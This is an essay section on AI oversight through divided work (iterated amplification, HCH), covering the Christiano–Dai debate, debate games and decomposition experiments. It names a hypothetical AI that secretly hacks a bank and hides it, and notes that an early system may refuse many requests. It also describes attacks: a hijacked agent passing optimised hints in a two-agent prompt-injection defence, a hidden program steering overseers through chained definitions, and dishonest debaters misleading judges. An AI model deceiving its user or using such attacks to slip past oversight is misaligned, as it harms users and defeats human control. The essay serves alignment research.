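In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of widening the channel between two agents. One agent reads the untrusted bug report and sends short hints to the other, which alone can change the code. With no hints, the second agent fixed no bugs. With hints of up to 100 characters, it fixed 62.5%, slightly more than an undefended agent, and standard attacks never succeeded. Raising the limit from 50 to 200 characters led to more fixed bugs but also to more successful attacks in a worst-case test.

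A hundred lowercase letters allow about 10¹⁴¹ strings, far more than Christiano considered safe or anyone could test, so the design also relies on a detector that screens the hints and on the second model's resistance to attack. A stronger attack, which took over the first agent completely and made it pass on optimised hints, succeeded in 11 of 232 cases. When the researchers ran those 11 cases five more times each, the attack never succeeded again. Its successes seem to have been largely a matter of chance, and Hu and colleagues propose voting across several runs as one remedy.

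## What small inputs cost and what they leave exposed

A good translator knows more French than they can explain. They picked up this knowledge over years of reading and can use it only by translating whole sentences. Dai raised this as a problem for any scheme that divides work into small pieces. If no overseer may read a whole sentence, nobody in the tree can use the translator's skill, and the translator can't pass it on as instructions either.

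Christiano accepted the loss and proposed to keep splitting tasks. He expected translations to get worse with repeated amplification until the system knew no French and could only suggest looking words up in a dictionary. It could then set out to learn about French, for instance by consulting a human translator. Outside information may contain attacks, so the system would have to weigh the information's usefulness against the risk. Christiano hoped this would at least separate the problem from the training of the agent.

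### Skills that nobody can take apart

Christiano also thought a tree could translate by explicit analysis. An agent would look for the sentence's meaning, then for English words to express it. To find the meaning, it would try every way of splitting the sentence in two, ask helpers what each half could mean and how plausible each meaning is, and ask which pairs of meanings fit together. The helpers would split the halves again. A 20-word sentence has 19 places for the first split and contains 210 runs of consecutive words, each of which may need a meaning. Other helpers would check whether a phrase is an idiom, or search a database for similar constructions.

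Dai replied that this takes a lot of linguistics, which a neural network trained on pairs of sentences can do without. Amplification may have to reach one skill by way of another that is harder to learn. In a similar example from chemistry, he said that a learning algorithm might predict a property of a molecule from examples, while a tree of overseers would have to simulate quantum mechanics, or discover it first if none of them knew any physics. Christiano answered that the tree only has to find whatever pattern the learning algorithm finds. That pattern will sometimes be a rule that works for no known reason, and then somebody needs a separate argument that it is safe to rely on.

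Mistakes are also harder to correct in a tree than in a neural network. Training a neural network automatically adjusts the parts that contributed to a wrong translation. A tree that picked the wrong reading of an ambiguous sentence may have relied on a huge number of helpers, and Dai saw no obvious way to tell which of them should have answered differently. Christiano would add the failed case to a store of experience for later decisions to draw on. He did not expect to repair trees by finding the helpers at fault.

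Dai's main worry was that helpfulness is a skill of the same kind. When he tried to describe what he does to be corrigible, he listed building a model of the user, using it to work out what the request means, and looking for an action that balances the request against the user's values while keeping the user in control. Each step draws on knowledge of people that he couldn't write down. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally and often miss ambiguities, because noticing them takes fluency. Learning from people outside the system has the same drawback, since long exchanges could corrupt those people and short ones would leave out much of what they know. Dai saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

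Saunders answered with an early version of the Overseer's Manual. He said researchers can spend as long as they like preparing an overseer, even one who reads very little on the job. Dai found it hard to imagine a preparation that would work on such small inputs without amounting to a hand-written program.

Part of the disagreement was about what "corrigibility" means. Suppose a user asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that the user would think this wrong. Dai counted this as a failure of corrigibility, but Christiano called it a failure of competence. To Christiano, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that the user would object. He thought people could reliably train an agent not to do that kind of thing, even if it understood its user poorly.

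Christiano asked for less than Dai had supposed. He required that the small-input overseer not introduce incorrigible optimisation as amplification proceeds, and that the system become more competent as it grows, including at modelling the user and detecting ambiguity. He was not optimistic about finding an overseer that was good at these things from the start. Dai then wrote that he had seriously misunderstood the term. Christiano considered Dai's objection reasonable, given what Christiano had published, but not decisive.

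The reply weakens Dai's argument, since an agent can refrain from deceiving people without a translator's feel for language. But it requires more than it seems to, because the two questions that locked away the saver's money introduced this kind of optimisation, and Christiano couldn't state the rule for avoiding it. Dai pointed out that until the system has learned to understand people, it will refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant would. Christiano doubted that this would necessarily make it more dangerous than a human assistant, because understanding the user is only one of many things that make an assistant safe.

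### A core for reasoning

The hope that competence will grow depends on what Christiano called universality. Enough copies of a small-input overseer working together might become arbitrarily smart, or they might get stuck at some level no matter how many are added. If they don't get stuck, the foundational questions form a "core" for reasoning, and a lookup table of human responses to those questions could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour if consulted often enough.

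If people are universal at all, some core must exist, because the set of every question a person can put into words in a lifetime would be one. That core would be useless for security, since it would include every attack a person could put into words. Christiano needed a small core, and he thought finding it would take a better understanding of intelligence.

He expected such a core to contain something like a method for answering philosophical questions. For example, it would automate the way people work towards the correct theory of decision-making instead of stating that theory. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders counted this among the hard problems that a low-bandwidth scheme has to solve before anyone can use it. With high-bandwidth overseers, researchers might put it off by giving a capable person a summary of the relevant considerations and trusting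 that person's judgement, at least while odd cases were rare.

Christiano estimated that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand, and about a 50% chance that it would use a messy one learned from humans. An explicit core would be much easier to analyse and check. A messy one, like the translator's French, might work without anybody being able to say why. Saunders's Lookup Table scenario assumes an explicit core, which even Christiano thought only about 50% likely if his scheme succeeds.

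### Judging a picture one pixel at a time

Christiano thought that a low-bandwidth tree could classify images, even though vision, too, seems to depend on seeing the whole. He based this on a game he had played three times, which was inspired by Geoffrey Irving, an AI researcher who was working on debate as a way of supervising AI. Two debaters try to convince a judge of what is in a picture that the judge can't see. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and supports this by saying that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The debate continues down to a disagreement about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed that the honest debater wins quite easily. The claims form a tree, and amplification could follow it upwards, from pixels to lines to ears to a cat.

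A commenter on Saunders's post objected that this works only when the debaters can say what distinguishes the categories. People can reliably tell apart photographs of two people who look alike, but often can't say from memory how the two differ. An honest debater who knows which person a photograph shows would then have no feature to point to. A sufficiently large tree might find the difference by measuring everything, but this would be quite unlike recognising a face and might take an enormous amount of work.

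OpenAI built a minimal version of the game with handwritten digits. The judge is a program trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels. Two agents who can see the whole image take turns revealing pixels until the judge has six. Six pixels matches the lower figure in Saunders's conversion table, but that table counted only shades of grey in fixed positions. Here the agents also choose the positions, and the standard grid of 28 by 28 pixels allows about 3 × 10¹⁴ choices of six, far more than the 10⁸ inputs that Christiano felt safe with. A dishonest debater would mislead the judge through the choice of pixels.

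*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* uses a smaller choice, four cells out of 36, which gives 58,905 possible combinations. It also compares debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from only one agent, and gives every method the same amount of selection. Both set-ups test whether a judge with a narrow view can get good answers from agents who see everything. In Christiano's low-bandwidth tree, no agent sees everything, so the honest side would have to find the pointed ears before mentioning them.

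### Harmless steps that add up to any program

Even if a small set of inputs is enough to build a capable system in which no input corrupts any overseer, the system as a whole may still be open to attack.

A commenter made this objection in a thread where Christiano had offered prizes for criticisms of his approach. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. Meta-execution can imitate one using short messages and pointers, as Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes. Each worker carries out a single step and sees only the current square, with pointers to the squares on either side.

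A worker in this arrangement needs to handle very few distinct inputs. A machine with 20 internal states and 10 symbols has only 200 combinations of state and symbol, and some universal machines are smaller. Alice's team could examine the responses to all 200 and find nothing wrong, and the tree could still run whatever program an attacker had put on the tape.

Running a program is harmless if the user asked for it. The danger is that the system might run one while trying to do something else. Suppose the business proposal with the long appendix now contains hundreds of defined terms that refer to one another, and no persuasive argument. Helpers who want to know what a clause means look up its terms, then the terms in those definitions, and so carry out a computation that the proposal's author designed. They return the result as the meaning of the clause. It recommends something the user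 would never have wanted, even though no helper read anything that could corrupt them.

The commenter granted that a particular system need not have this weakness just because meta-execution allows it. But computing systems often turn out to be able to run any computation, even when nobody intended it. In return-oriented programming, a hacking technique, an attacker who can't insert any code gains control by chaining together fragments of the existing program. A system flexible enough to answer general questions would probably be hard to protect from a similar attack.

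Saunders also raised a problem specific to small inputs. Designers may have to accept that their system can run arbitrary programs and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or seldom work. Small inputs could then make the whole system less secure, even if they make each overseer more secure, because overseers who see only fragments are less able to notice that an input is strange. Someone reading the whole appendix might wonder why a business proposal needs hundreds of interlocking definitions.

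This objection challenges the core of Christiano's complexity argument. The argument shows at most that a group can avoid giving any member an input that corrupts them, but a program on the tape doesn't need to corrupt any member. Christiano thought security and reliability amplification could probably deal with harmful patterns that spread through a group, since both work on groups as well as individuals. He also said the tools for analysing this were missing.

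Ought considered a more direct remedy, a command that turns the entire tree of questions and answers into data, so that other workers could look for failures that nobody can see from their own part of the tree. But these workers would also inspect the tree in small pieces. Ought suspected a bootstrapping problem, in which workers can reason about a large computation piece by piece only if the system already has the ability this reasoning was meant to provide.

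### Letting overseers read more

Some proposed solutions restore a wider view to part of the system. One is to have a high-bandwidth tree design the low-bandwidth overseer, which relies on that tree staying small enough to avoid attack. Designers who can read freely could supply some of the unspoken knowledge that Dai found missing, at least the part that can be written down. But they could not protect the finished tree from a program hidden in its input, because its overseers would still see only fragments.

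In a later discussion, a researcher who took up Dai's questions thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive and preferred to handle strange inputs with "filtered HCH". The name suggests screening what the overseers read instead of limiting it to a short list. The filter then has to recognise attacks, and whatever does the filtering has to read them, like the quarantined model in defences against prompt injection. The other participant recalled that Christiano was still evenly split between the two kinds of overseer when he last discussed the matter.

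A safe system needs to be competitive because people may otherwise choose an unsafe one that works better. Christiano wanted the overhead of alignment, as a proportion of the total, to shrink towards zero as systems became more complex. He said that a constant overhead of even one or ten times what the unaligned AI requires would make him pessimistic. A scheme that takes hundreds of questions to read a sentence can meet this standard only if a trained model learns to skip nearly all of them.

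Saunders mentioned two further options in 2018. Researchers could keep the high-bandwidth overseer, even if it is insecure, and rely on techniques that improve the trained model's worst-case behaviour. Or they could use a high-bandwidth system only for limited tasks and a limited time, while they look for something that scales. He also thought high-bandwidth experiments were worth doing in any case, because if people who can read freely fail to divide a problem, people who can read very little will too.

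### Experiments on divided work

Ought ran experiments of that kind with people. In one, Ought (2020) prepared 51 short arguments, each with claims at three levels, about 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert. A participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true given the evidence. At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. An argument passed only if the combined estimate for every step was above a threshold.

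This method identified some bad arguments, because arguments for false claims contained steps that looked implausible on their own. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, and requiring every step to pass suits that aim. But it also makes good arguments more likely to fail the longer they are. If a sound step passes 90% of the time, a three-step argument passes 73% of the time and a twenty-step argument only 12%.

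Ought later replaced the people with language models. In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a developer split a task into steps for a model, compared the results with known correct answers, found the step that failed, and split or rewrote it. On papers held back for testing, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about research on language processing. Splitting the task helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts.

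These gains came from a human who could see every step and knew the right answers, which HCH does not provide. Reppert and colleagues also cite evidence that division tends to fail when the answers are combined. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) found that when a model had answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Prompting the model to ask and answer follow-up questions narrowed the gap.

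More recent systems leave the splitting to the model. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it up, and call itself on the pieces. The system handled inputs more than ten times longer than the model can normally take in. With GPT-5 on four kinds of long-text task, it outperformed repeatedly condensing the text by a median of 26%, and the coding agent Claude Code by a median of 13%, at comparable cost. They also trained a small model to work this way, and it beat the version without that training by a median of 28%.

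By default the recursion goes only one level deep, so the model can consult copies of itself but the copies can't consult anyone. HCH has no such limit. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a replication with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, tried two levels and reports that the models made redundant calls, lost the required output format, and used far more time and text. Two levels is tiny by Christiano's standards, so this is a bad sign for prompting ordinary models to act as overseers, though it is weaker evidence about models trained to do so.

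*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter arrangement that is closer to HCH. The model opens a separate workspace for each subproblem, has access only to that workspace, and passes only the answer back to the level above. Each view is therefore local, but not necessarily small enough to test exhaustively.

In Saunders's terms, all of these systems have high-bandwidth overseers. No finite list restricts what a call may read, and the level above reads the reply, so an attack on one call could spread to others. The experiments measure accuracy and cost on texts not written to cause harm. They make it more plausible that systems that divide work can be capable, which was very uncertain in 2018, but they provide no evidence that dividing work makes a system harder to attack. The prompt injection tests address that question more directly, but they use only two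 agents, not a tree.

It is also unsettled how the full training scheme performs outside toy problems. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, list iterated amplification among the methods that researchers had proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Their experiment tested a much simpler limit on what people read. An AI fact-checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict, and the researchers varied how much of this they showed to human raters. On 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Of the ten conditions tested on these sentences, only showing search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, made raters significantly more accurate than working unaided. Using raters with this help for the uncertain sentences and the AI's verdict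 for the rest raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, against 87.7% for the AI alone. The advantage of seeing only the evidence faded as raters gained practice. The fact-checker was sometimes wrong, but it was not trying to deceive them.
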